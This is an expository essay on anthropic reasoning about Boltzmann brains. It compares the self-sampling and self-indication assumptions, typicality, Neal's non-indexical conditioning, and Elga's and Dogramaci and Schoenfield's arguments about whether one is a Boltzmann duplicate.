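The toy comparison is the special case with one orderly observation, 999,999 disordered ones, and *n* and *p* both equal to 1,000. The factor is then about 500,000, so you would end up undecided between A and B only if you had started out thinking B about 500,000 times more plausible.

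Page's formula also puts a ceiling on the penalty. Once *p* is much larger than *n*, the factor is close to 1 + N_D/N_O, however many brains there are. If Theory B had a trillion brains instead of a billion, the likelihood of your evidence would fall only from two in a million to one in a million. Dorr and Arntzenius say that a larger ratio of brains to ordinary observers makes it harder to save the theory with a favorable prior, but on Page's assumptions this is true only up to a point. Beyond it, the penalty depends almost entirely on how many disordered experiences are possible for each orderly one. Page doesn't estimate that number, but he takes it to be so large that it should be easy to find a theory without brains that is penalized less for its complexity.

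The argument depends on a rule that Page defended ten years earlier in *Typicality Defended* (2007), a reply to James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. The rule requires the probabilities that a theory assigns to all possible observations to add up to 1. Suppose a theory says that one region of the universe contains an observer who sees D₁, and 999 regions contain observers who see D₂. Both observations certainly exist, so the probabilities that they exist add up to 2. But you make only one of them, and Page gives you a probability of 0.001 for D₁ and 0.999 for D₂. *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (Page 2014) compares this to a contest in which every theorist has the same budget of probability to divide among the possible observations. Without the budget, a theory could get a perfect score by predicting that everything happens somewhere.

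Page had used similar reasoning to argue that our vacuum probably decays within tens of billions of years, since otherwise Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers. Hartle and Srednicki call such conclusions "astounding", and *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* calls Page a "presumptuous physicist". The name alludes to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to settle a question in cosmology without experiments. According to the post, anyone who rejects SIA because of the philosopher should perhaps also reject SSA because of the physicist.

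The two cases are less alike than their names suggest. SIA favors a theory for having more observers who could be you. The likelihood argument counts against a theory because of what most of its observers experience, so a billion simulated people who all have your evidence, as in Theory S, don't count against it. Page's argument also relies on empirical inputs, namely the measured expansion of the universe and an estimate of how often Boltzmann brains form. You can observe that your experience is orderly without doing any research, but that doesn't make the observation weaker evidence.

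The charge does have force against Page's confidence in his particular conclusion. Orderly experience counts against every theory in which disordered brains dominate, but it fits the alternatives equally well, including an unstable vacuum, a vacuum in which nothing fluctuates, and a universe that repeats. A physicist who prefers vacuum decay to the others needs another reason.

### Hartle and Srednicki on typicality

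Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, deny that your place among other observers is evidence at all. They imagine two theories of how intelligent life develops. One predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and, because Jupiter is so large, far outnumber humans. The other predicts no such beings. Hartle and Srednicki say it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans untypical of intelligent life in the solar system.

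They trace the mistake to one step. If there are H humans and J jovians, a believer in typicality reasons "I might have been a jovian" and multiplies the likelihood by:

H / (H + J)

With a thousand jovians per human, this factor is 1/1001. It would be right if some outside agency had drawn one intelligent being at random and reported that it was human. No such draw took place, and they use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as if it had. They add that they are both human, yet multiplying by the factor twice would clearly be wrong. On their account, the data are only that there are a certain number of humans. Since nobody has counted the jovians, the likelihood is a sum over every possible number of jovians, so the jovians do not affect it.

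Their general rule is that a theory should be tested by the probability that our data occur at least once. They illustrate it with a universe that goes through N cycles, each of them either red or blue. In each cycle there is a probability *q* that an observer exists. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. You observe red. If N_R is the number of red cycles in a theory, the likelihood is:

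P(at least one observer sees red) = 1 − (1 − q)^(N_R)

Suppose there are 10,000 cycles, all red on the first theory and 1,000 red on the second. If *q* is one in a million, the likelihoods are about 0.01 and 0.001, so seeing red favors the all-red theory by ten to one, as common sense suggests. If *q* is one in a hundred, both likelihoods are above 0.9999, and seeing red is almost no evidence for either theory over the other. By the same rule, your orderly experience doesn't favor Theory A or Theory B, because on both theories someone is certain to have it.

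The obvious difficulty is that your observation lost its value only because the universe has more observers in it. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) makes the point with a laboratory experiment. One theory gives an electron a tiny probability ε of being found with its spin up, and a rival gives the same tiny probability to spin down. You find spin up, and would normally reject the first theory. But if L laboratories in the universe do the experiment, the probability that at least one finds spin up on the first theory is:

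1 − (1 − ε)^L

If each laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance (ε) of getting a certain result, the probability that at least one of ten million laboratories gets it is above 0.9999. If our evidence were only that some laboratory got the result, nobody could draw conclusions from any experiment, because nobody knows how many laboratories (L) there are. It would even be unwise to build a second laboratory, since that would weaken the results of the first.

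Azhar and colleagues object that scientists have never relied only on what an observation establishes for certain. In a textbook problem, one urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball. The probability that you chose the first urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5, even though the draw establishes for certain only that your urn contained a white ball, which was true of both urns.

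Hartle and Srednicki could answer that someone drew the ball at random, whereas nobody drew you. Page agrees that nobody did, but he sees a parallel in quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a measurement occurs and nothing selects one, yet physicists get the right predictions by calculating as if something did.

Azhar and colleagues test the distinction with a thought experiment about clones. While a person sleeps, someone replaces them with five identical clones in five rooms. Each clone has a creation number from 1 to 5, which is their room number, and a second number assigned by a fair random process. The clones can bet on either number, losing $1 for a wrong guess and winning $10 for a right one. Then each clone is cloned again, and the procedure repeats 100 times. By the end, 99.77% of the clones have made money, whichever kind of number they bet on.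 A clone given unlabeled lists of their past creation numbers and random numbers could not tell which list was random. If a clone should assign a probability of 1/5 to each random number, it is hard to see why they shouldn't do the same for each creation number.

This argument works well for people who don't know which room they are in. It applies less well to jovians, since no human was ever unsure whether they were one. Azhar and colleagues accept this and agree that the original Jupiter argument is absurd. They replace the jovians with people on Earth who carry an undetectable gene. On one theory, carriers outnumber everyone else by 1,000 to 1, and on the other there are none. A drug for a rare illness cures carriers and harms everyone else. A doctor who believes the first theory gives you the drug, and it harms you. That result had a probability of 1/1001 on the first theory and 1 on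 the second, so the doctor should now strongly doubt that carriers exist. Here the typicality factor is correct, because before the treatment you could have been either kind of person.

Hartle and Srednicki later allowed a version of typicality, provided it is stated openly. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) say that a physical theory describes the universe as a whole but does not specify which copy of our data is us. To predict our own observations, a physicist must also assume a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability that each copy is us. Observations test the theory and the distribution together, and the distribution needs its own prior.

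This changes the toy comparison a great deal. Suppose you give equal credence to two assumptions, that you are a random member of all observers (the wide class) and that you are a random observer with your evidence. Pairing each assumption with Theory A or Theory B gives four combinations, each with a prior of 1/4. Your evidence has a likelihood of about two in a million under B with the wide class, and 1 under the other three. That combination is nearly eliminated, and the others end up at about 1/3 each. Your credence in B and your credence in the wide class each fall only from 1/2 to 1/3. Even if you were 99% confident in the wide class at first, B would still end up at about 1%, thousands of times higher than in the original calculation.

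Whether this makes the theory safe depends on which distributions deserve credence. Azhar and colleagues report that Srednicki and Hartle are willing to accept a brain-dominated theory if it comes with a distribution that places us close to a Big Bang. Azhar and colleagues object that the same freedom would let any theory predict anything. In a large enough universe, some observer measures the cosmic background radiation at 5 kelvin, so a distribution that says we are that observer makes the theory predict 5 kelvin. Srednicki and Hartle can give contrived distributions a low prior, but "we live near a Big Bang" is not obviously contrived. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that reason doesn't require an even distribution either. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which equally natural ways of choosing a line across a circle "at random" give different probabilities. If that is right, a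 physicist who assumes typicality is making a substantive assumption, as Srednicki and Hartle say.

### The lizards of Tau Ceti

In a 2010 book that Dorr and Arntzenius quote, Carroll gives a case similar to the Jupiter example. Two theories are identical except that one says 10 trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet of the star Tau Ceti, and the other says nobody lives there. Most people would say we can't yet tell which is true. But if we are typical observers, the first theory predicts that we should be lizards. Since we aren't, we seem to have refuted it without looking at the planet.

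The strength of the refutation depends on who else exists. If the only observers besides any lizards are about 8 billion humans, your being human has a probability of about 1 in 1,250 on the lizard theory and 1 on its rival. If both theories also contain a quadrillion observers elsewhere, the lizards lower that probability by only about 1%. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that Carroll doesn't say which case he means, but they accept that in the first case Proportion counts heavily against the lizard theory.

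The blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* tries to avoid this result. "Tau Ceti" names a star that we pick out from where we are, so a theory about lizards at Tau Ceti already implies that they live somewhere else. Given that theory, you were never likely to be a lizard, so finding that you are human is no evidence against it. This may well explain why Carroll's example seems so clear, but the problem returns in the choice of priors. Suppose you give equal prior credence to two worlds described from the outside, one with a human planet and a lizard planet, and one with only a human planet. Proportion then assigns nearly all of your credence in the first world to being a lizard, and only 1/1,250 of it to the claim "I am human, and lizards live at that star over there." The post's answer works if we should instead give equal credence to claims made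 from our own position. In any case, it does not carry over to brain-dominated cosmologies, which do not pick out their brains by location relative to us.

Dorr and Arntzenius defend the result itself, with four theories that are equally simple. All of them say that the number of solar systems is finite but so large that even very rare forms of life will appear somewhere:

- T0: life evolves in a solar system with a tiny probability ε, and is then probably human-like, with five toes on each foot and two kinds of base pair in its DNA, as ours has.
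- T1: human-like life has probability ε, and lizard-like life 10,000ε.
- T2: human-like creatures with five toes have probability ε, and those with six toes 10,000ε.
- T3: human-like creatures with two kinds of base pair have probability ε, and those with three or more 10,000ε.

They start with T3. If scientists had thought of T0 and T3 before anyone examined human DNA, the discovery that we have only two kinds of base pair would surely have favored T0 strongly, just as the measurement of 34.31 favored one value of the constant. T2 differs only in that people have always known how many toes they have, and when you get evidence shouldn't affect how much it supports a theory. Then they ask what could distinguish T2 from T1. Scaly skin and cold blood seem no more relevant than toes. If the mental lives of lizards were profoundly unlike ours, it might be reasonable not to count them as observers,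 or to count them for less, but then Proportion would no longer penalize T1.

The DNA case is a serious problem for the rule that a theory need only make our data occur. T3 is practically certain to produce people with two kinds of base pair somewhere, so by that rule the discovery would not be evidence at all. The toe case also succeeds, because evidence doesn't lose its force by being familiar. But neither case needs a reference class wider than human-like creatures. Someone could accept both verdicts and still say that they could not have been a lizard. Dorr and Arntzenius have shown that it is hard to draw a principled line that excludes lizards, but not that a reasonable person must include them. They also allow the line to be blurred.

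Dorr and Arntzenius argue that stricter standards for observers would make almost no difference in realistic cases, even though most Boltzmann brains barely qualify and so might seem easier to exclude than lizards. If only embodied creatures counted, or only creatures that live long enough to think properly, chance would still produce far more of them after the stars have died than evolution produced before, and most of those would see nothing like a cup of tea in a comfortable room. Requiring that observers be able to reason corresponds to the second row of the table. If only one in a thousand of Theory B's disordered brains could think clearly about the chaos around it, your evidence would still have a likelihood of just 1 in 500 on that theory. To remove the penalty completely, the class must exclude clear thinkers simply because their surroundings are disordered, which is close to counting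 only five-toed bipeds when the question is how many toes you have.

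## Should a theory gain credence by containing more observers like you?

SSA with a wide reference class counts heavily against Theory B, but B contains more observers who share your evidence: 2,000, against 1,000 in Theory A. SIA treats this as a reason to believe B. It first multiplies each theory's odds by its number of observers, any of whom could be you before you look at your evidence. SSA then multiplies the odds by the share of those observers who have your evidence:

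| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| Number of observers (SIA) | 1,000 | 1,000,001,000 |
| Share with your evidence (SSA) | 1 | 2,000 / 1,000,001,000 |
| Final odds | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Your credence in B ends up at 2/3, compared with two in a million under SSA alone. Half the observers in B who have your evidence are Boltzmann brains, so if you divide that credence equally among them, your credence in being a brain is 1/3.

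The disordered brains no longer matter, because they raise the second row as much as they lower the third. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proved that this happens with any reference class, provided that it includes everyone who has your evidence. If D(T) is the number of such observers in theory T, and R(T) is the size of the class:

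P(T | E) is proportional to P(T) × R(T) × D(T) / R(T) = P(T) × D(T)

In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers to define SIA directly as this last expression, which avoids choosing a reference class. Only the number of observers in your situation matters. Neal illustrates this with the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. Bacteria outnumber humans by about 10^21 to one, so SSA with a reference class of all intelligent beings would make the theory about 10^21 times less probable. Combining SSA with SIA leaves the theory's probability unchanged, because you already know you are not a bacterium.

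### A universe full of your duplicates

SIA's bonus for duplicates can grow without limit, whereas Page's penalty for disordered brains is bounded. Suppose Theory B had a trillion brains, a million of them with your evidence. Under SIA, the odds would be 1,001,000 to 1,000 in favor of B, so your credence in B would be 99.9%, and your credence that you are a brain would be 99.8%.

In Carroll's long-lived universe, about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains form. Neal estimates that a human brain can hold about 10^(30 billion) different sets of memories, assuming each of its 10^11 neurons stores one bit. If only one Boltzmann brain in 10^(30 billion) had your memories, you would still have about e^(10^122) duplicates, because dividing by 10^(30 billion) lowers the exponent by only about 7 × 10^10. Avni notes in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle* that leading cosmological theories predict such duplicates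 for every brain on Earth.

SIA therefore favors the long-lived universe over a short-lived one by a factor of about e^(10^122). No astronomical discovery could reverse this. Neal thinks almost any scientific observation has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, so an apparent proof that the vacuum will soon decay would shift the odds by a factor of perhaps a billion. You would still be certain that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and, by the indifference principle, almost certain that you are one.

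Most people would take this as a refutation of something, but the conclusion needs both SIA and indifference among duplicates. With indifference alone, the result depends on the credence you give to Theory B:

| Rule for choosing between A and B | Credence in B | Credence in being a brain |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all observers in the class | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| SSA, only duplicates in the class | 50% | 25% |
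| SIA | 67% | 33% |

Suppose instead you keep SIA and reject indifference, perhaps because you think your evidence shows that you are not a brain. You would then be certain that you are an ordinary person, but your credence in B would still be 2/3 because of brains that you are certain you are not. This is hard to justify, since SIA is supposed to count only observers who could be you. A more consistent approach is to give each duplicate brain the same weight *w* in both steps:

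odds of B against A = (1,000 + 1,000*w*) to 1,000

P(you are a brain) = 1,000*w* / (2,000 + 1,000*w*)

If *w* is 1, these formulas give the original result. If *w* is 0, the two theories have equal credence and you are certainly not a brain. So you can accept SIA and still believe that you are an ordinary person, but only if you can justify giving the brains almost no weight. In Carroll's universe, *w* would have to be well below e^(−10^122). Carlsmith's version of SIA rules this out because he assumes indifference.

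### The Incubator

SIA's supporters have reasons for it that don't depend on cosmology. In Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment, the world consists of a dungeon with 100 numbered cells and a machine that creates people. The machine creates one person in cell 1 and then flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates a person in each of the other 99 cells. If it lands tails, the machine creates no one else. You wake up in a cell knowing all this, and later you learn that you are in cell 1.

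Under SSA, your credence in heads is 1/2 when you wake up. Your chance of being in cell 1 is 1/100 given heads and 1 given tails, so when you learn the cell number your credence in heads becomes:

(1/100 × 1/2) / (1/100 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/101

Under SIA, your credence in heads is 100/101 when you wake up, because heads creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in cell 1 divides the odds of heads by 100, so your credence falls to 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius accept a credence of 1/101 after you learn this. They find it hard to take seriously the view that your credence should be 1/2 both before and after, because you are certain to be in cell 1 if the coin lands tails and unlikely to be there if it lands heads.

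The answer 1/101 becomes harder to accept if the machine hasn't flipped the coin yet. Carlsmith imagines that you know you are the only person in existence, and God is about to flip a fair coin to decide whether to create a million more people. If those people belong to your reference class, then under SSA you should be nearly certain that he won't. Carlsmith also imagines a boulder rolling toward a puppy that you can't reach. You firmly resolve that if the boulder hits the puppy, you will press a button that creates a trillion people. Under SSA you should expect the boulder to swerve, since otherwise you would be an extremely unusual observer. Under SIA you should expect it to keep rolling, because the extra people would know that they aren't you.

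Neal supports SIA's answers with a case that involves no unusual physics or memory loss. A sailor who visits two women in different cities flips a fair coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of them. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child given heads and was certain to have one given tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you then learn that your city comes first, your birth was certain either way, so the probability rises to 1/2. SIA gives the same two answers. SSA with a reference class of only the sailor's children gives 1/2 and then 2/3.

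Your mother's reasoning is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because she existed before the coin flip and could have remained childless. Nobody in the Incubator is in that position. To get SIA's answer there, you have to think of yourself as someone who might never have existed and who was more likely to exist the more people the machine created. Carlsmith illustrates this with a story in which God draws people from a huge hat of possible people. He admits the story is metaphysically suspicious, but says the rule for updating is what matters. Dorr and Arntzenius point out a technical problem with treating existence as ordinary evidence. The probability that you exist would have to rise in proportion to the number of observers, however many there were, but a probability can't exceed 1. They conclude that a supporter of SIA should instead build a bias toward large populations into the prior probabilities.

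### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of a finite universe. The first predicts a trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion. The evidence supports both equally, and physicists are preparing a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. In Carlsmith's extended version, the experiment favors the first theory by a factor of a thousand, and the philosopher bets on the second anyway. After more experiments, the evidence favors the first theory by a factor of a million, but SIA still gives odds of a million to one for the second.

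*Is Many Likelier Than Few?* finds every argument for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and describes SIA as an ad hoc way to escape the doomsday argument. That argument applies SSA to the human population. Suppose you give a 10% chance to a future in which only 200 billion people ever live and a 90% chance to one with 200 trillion. Your position among the first 200 billion is 1,000 times more probable in the smaller population, so your credence in early extinction rises to about 99%. SIA multiplies the odds on the larger population by 1,000, which returns your credence in early extinction to 10%.

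Dorr and Arntzenius apply the objection to the open scientific question of how easily intelligent life evolves. In a finite universe, the more easily it evolves, the more observers exist. If our priors favored large populations, we should already be confident that intelligent life evolves easily. Even though we have met no aliens, we should expect the average galaxy to contain many inhabited solar systems. Dorr and Arntzenius think this could be true but call it absurd to be confident of it now.

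Neal's model of alien contact answers part of this objection. Your evidence includes the fact that no other species has colonized Earth or made itself known to you. Let *p* measure how easily planets produce intelligent life, including someone with your memories. Let *f* measure how likely a species is to interfere with others, and let V measure how much of space and time could have affected Earth. The expected number of species that would have interfered is *fp*V, so:

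P(someone like you exists) is proportional to *p* × e^(−*fp*V)

Your evidence is most likely when *fp*V = 1, and beyond that point easier evolution makes it less likely. Neal works through an example with one factor in *p*, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular. The factor's prior average is 0.111. If other species can't affect Earth, SIA-style reasoning raises it to 0.137. With V = 1 it rises only to 0.116, and with V = 10 it stays at 0.111.

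The model limits the product of *f* and *p*, not *p* itself. Intelligent life could still be very common if few species ever travel or send signals, so the model weakens Dorr and Arntzenius's objection but doesn't remove it. The model doesn't help with Boltzmann brains. Those that form in the far future can't interfere with Earth today, so a theory can contain more of them without making your evidence less likely.

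### Carlsmith's case for accepting the result

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a bad result, but argues that SSA has equally bad ones. He changes the story so that Earth lies at the center of a finite sphere, and the two theories give the sphere different sizes. You know you are at the center, so both theories contain the same number of observers in your situation. SIA therefore favors neither theory and leaves the question to the physicists. SSA with all observers in the reference class makes you almost certain that the sphere is small, and you would lose the same bets as the philosopher.

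He argues more broadly that the result comes from reasoning people accept in small cases. If having twice as many observers in your situation makes a theory twice as likely, he sees no reason why the rule should stop working when the ratio is a trillion. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone with 90% credence in SIA and 10% in SSA might end up with about 10% credence in the theory with fewer observers, rather than one in a trillion.

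This last point offers little protection against Boltzmann brains. With 90% credence in SIA, you would still be about 90% confident in a brain-dominated universe. Carlsmith also recognizes that SIA can favor hypotheses much stranger than the philosopher's. Someone could propose that an enormous number of hidden realms overlap with ours, all full of people having your exact experience, and could increase that number faster than your prior credence shrinks. He compares this to the problem in decision theory where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh everything else, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. He also thinks SIA probably leads to certainty that the population is infinite, which raises a separate problem about how to count.

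Neal defends the presumptuous conclusion only for theories that disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. One example is L. S. Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region contains 1/20 of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Under SIA, the odds start at 20 to 1 against Marochnik's theory and become even if astronomers discover that the Sun is in the special region. Under SSA, the odds start even, and the same discovery makes them 20 to 1 in favor of the theory.

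To decide which is right, Neal imagines that a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in every star, whichever theory is true. When the beings in our Sun discover humans, they count this as 20 to 1 evidence against Marochnik's theory, since on that theory most stars have no planets like ours. When they learn where the Sun is, they return to even odds. If they count only their own kind in the reference class, this is ordinary reasoning about evidence, and it matches SIA. Neal argues that humans who share all their information with these beings should agree with them. Someone using SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and plasma beings in one class, but then human conclusions about planets depend on how many beings live in stars, which seems irrelevant.

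Neal finds no similar support for SIA when theories disagree about the size of the universe, and he draws no firm conclusion there. His test is also hard to extend to Boltzmann brains, because a companion floating next to a brain would see the empty space around the brain, so the two would have different information.

### Conditioning on everything except "I"

Neal himself rejects both SIA and SSA. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, tells you to use all your evidence, including every detail of your memories, but to leave out the fact that it is yours. The evidence is then "someone exists with exactly these memories". If a theory contains N observers who might have had them, each with a small independent probability ε, the likelihood is:

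P(someone has your exact memories | T) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

Neal's rule has the same form as Hartle and Srednicki's, that a theory need only make our data occur, but Neal includes more in the data. He imagines that you are one of between 1 and 20 people in an experiment, with each number equally likely. You flip a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that someone got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 participants is 0.069. But you also know your age, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Any given participant is extremely unlikely to match all of this, so doubling the number of participants almost exactly doubles the chance that one does. The probability of 20 participants becomes 20/210, or about 0.095. You get the same answer by reasoning that the experimenters were more likely to recruit *you* if they recruited more people.

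When Nε is much smaller than 1, the likelihood is approximately Nε, so Neal's rule favors larger populations just as SIA does. When Nε is much larger than 1, the likelihood is almost exactly 1, and adding more observers has no effect. If ε is one in a trillion:

| Observers on the smaller theory | Observers on the larger theory | Likelihoods | Factor favoring the larger theory |
|---|---|---|---|
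| 1,000 | 1 million | 10^−9 and 10^−6 | 1,000 |
| 100 trillion | 100,000 trillion | both about 1 | 1 |

In the toy comparison, someone with your evidence is certain to exist under every theory, so Neal's rule leaves your credences in the theories unchanged. It also leaves your credences in Bostrom's two temperatures unchanged if the universe is large enough. In a universe small enough that nobody else has your memories, someone who remembers everything you do, including a reading of 2.7 kelvin, is much more likely to exist if the temperature is 2.7 kelvin, so the rule favors that temperature.

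Neal calculates that the universe would have to be about 10^(30 billion) times larger than the part we can observe before you should expect ordinary biology to produce a duplicate of you. He advises ignoring theories of larger universes, including infinite ones. He says that people ignore infinity in everyday life, and that ethics would run into trouble if everything that could happen did happen somewhere. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably large universe and an infinite one could affect conclusions about our own region. Distant duplicates can't affect us, and if you ever received news from their regions, remembering it would make duplicates of you rarer still.

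Dorr and Arntzenius call this policy "patently unreasonable". Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, adds that Neal's own rule favors a universe large enough that it almost certainly contains you, unless its prior probability is extremely low. The long-lived universe is one example, and by Neal's estimates his rule could favor it over a short-lived one by a factor of up to about 10^(30 billion). Dorr and Arntzenius point out that any rule that leaves out "I" pushes you toward very large universes, and that once you believe in one, your observations no longer help you decide which one you live in.

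Tomasik suggests keeping Neal's rule for small worlds and adding indifference among duplicates for large ones. If a single multiverse contains regions with different physical constants, indifference implies that you are probably in a region where most observers with your evidence live. But it doesn't settle which multiverse exists. For that, he considers giving more credence to theories with more copies of you, which brings back SIA.

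The rule can also fail without an enormous universe. In another of Carlsmith's cases, God flips a coin and creates ten people either way. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue. If it lands tails, all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red. SSA and SIA both give heads a probability of 1/11, since red jackets are ten times more common given tails. Now suppose everyone with a red jacket has exactly the same experiences. Someone with your evidence then exists however the coin lands, so Neal's rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2. Neal doubts that exact duplicates could exist in practice, because two people's experiences would always differ in some small detail, such as the path of a fly on the wall. But physics might produce exact duplicates in the form of Boltzmann brains.

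## If you have countless Boltzmann duplicates, are you probably one of them?

Suppose you know that Theory B is true. The world then contains 1,000 ordinary observers with your evidence and 1,000 Boltzmann brains that share it exactly. SIA and the penalty for disordered brains no longer matter, because they affect only which theory to believe. You still have to decide how to divide your credence among your duplicates.

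The answer matters because of a sceptical argument, which Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, put in two steps:

1. By ordinary scientific reasoning, you come to accept a theory in which most observers with your exact experience are Boltzmann brains.
2. You treat yourself as a random member of that group and conclude that you are almost certainly a brain.

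Descartes could only point out that a deceiving demon was possible, but here a respectable physical theory predicts the deceived observers. Carroll rejects step 1 by giving theories that predict a universe full of Boltzmann brains such a low prior that no evidence could make them credible. Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept step 1 and reject step 2.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known defence of step 2 is Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil does not care about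 the duplicate, so he has a reason to surrender only if he might *be* the duplicate.

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but so does his duplicate. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. He can't work out the time from that, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

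This shows that Dr. Evil should be uncertain, but not that he should be exactly 50% confident. For that, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a man named Al in his sleep, so that both wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the result has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

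- P(heads) = 10%
- P(heads | I am Al) = 10%
- P(heads | either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 10%

Al has learned nothing about the coin, and the coin has nothing to do with who he is, so the first two claims are hard to dispute. To support the third, Elga changes the experiment. The researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes, knowing this arrangement, should still give heads a probability of 10%, since someone was going to wake with exactly these experiences either way. If he instead trusted his memory of being Al, he would infer that the coin landed heads. Whoever woke would then always infer heads, although the coin lands tails nine times out of ten.

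The rest is algebra. Let HA stand for "heads and I am Al", TD for "tails and I am the duplicate", and so on. The last two claims give:

P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD)) = 10%

So P(TA) equals P(TD). Tails has a probability of 90%, so each is 45%. P(HA) is then 5%, which leaves 5% for P(HD). Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al. The coin did not affect the duplication, so the same holds if nobody tosses one. Elga uses the same method for any two duplicates in the same world.

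Elga's principle has to be restricted to duplicates within one world. He calls it absurd to give equal credence to every situation that would feel like yours, including merely possible ones. You can reasonably have very little credence that nothing exists except one deluded brain. The principle applies only once you believe your own world contains duplicates. He illustrates the difference with a story of Hartry Field's, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". That man has a real reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains.

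For Theory B, the principle gives:

P(you are a brain | B, E) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 1/2

If one brain in a million still has your evidence, adding more brains pushes the answer towards 1:

| Boltzmann brains | Your duplicates among them | Credence in being a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 99.9% |

Elga admits some discomfort with his principle. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would suffer if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions. The fate of the Earth would then depend on who made more brains.

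Applying the principle to Boltzmann brains raises a more serious difficulty. Elga assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so the duplicate's memories accurately record Dr. Evil's life. Dr. Evil can therefore trust that the Force sent the message and doubt only that he is the man he remembers being. A Boltzmann brain's memories aren't a record of anything, so if you are one, you have no reason to think that any cosmologist ever supported Theory B. We avoided this difficulty by stipulating that the theory is true. Someone who learned the theory from books can't do that, although *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) treats the resulting threat of instability as an illusion.

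David Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), gives a more direct defence of dividing credence equally among duplicates. Scientists usually prefer one hypothesis to another because it is simpler or explains more. "I am this duplicate" and "I am that one" describe the same world, so neither can be simpler. He also suggests that you could avoid the sceptical result if only the present exists, as some philosophers believe. You would then need to be indifferent only among duplicates who exist now, and could ignore the brains of the far future. This wouldn't help in an infinite universe, where chance is assembling some of your duplicates at this moment.

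### What your evidence says about you

Dogramaci and Schoenfield's argument against step 2 uses only Bayes's rule. Let E be your total evidence. They grant that E strongly supports a universe full of brains, including many that share E. Then they ask how E affects the odds that *you* are a brain:

P(brain | E) / P(ordinary | E) = [P(brain) / P(ordinary)] × [P(E | brain) / P(E | ordinary)]

Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume very low prior odds that you are a Boltzmann brain rather than an ordinary observer. Before you heard of modern cosmology, you were justified in being confident that you were an ordinary person, and they assume that some reply to traditional scepticism explains why. They set aside demons and similar possibilities, leaving only the options that you are a brain or an ordinary observer. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, you should be 50% confident that you are a brain only if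 E is 100 times more probable for a brain than for an ordinary observer.

They argue that E is in fact *less* probable for a brain, and they check this on two views of what evidence is. On one view, your evidence is how your experience feels. An ordinary observer's experiences must be coherent enough to represent a real environment reliably. A brain, as in Page's model, could just as easily have any of endless incoherent ones. On the other view, your evidence is what your experience tells you about your surroundings, such as "here is an apple". A Boltzmann brain would almost certainly have nothing around it but empty space, so this evidence is even less probable for a brain. (Some philosophers deny that duplicates share all their evidence, but Dogramaci and Schoenfield grant it.)

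They attribute the appeal of the sceptical argument to the mistaken assumption that confirmation is transitive. Learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 raises the probability that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it cannot have landed on 3 or 4. Similarly, your evidence can raise the probability that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, and the universe being full of them can raise the probability that you are one, even though your evidence lowers the probability that you are one.

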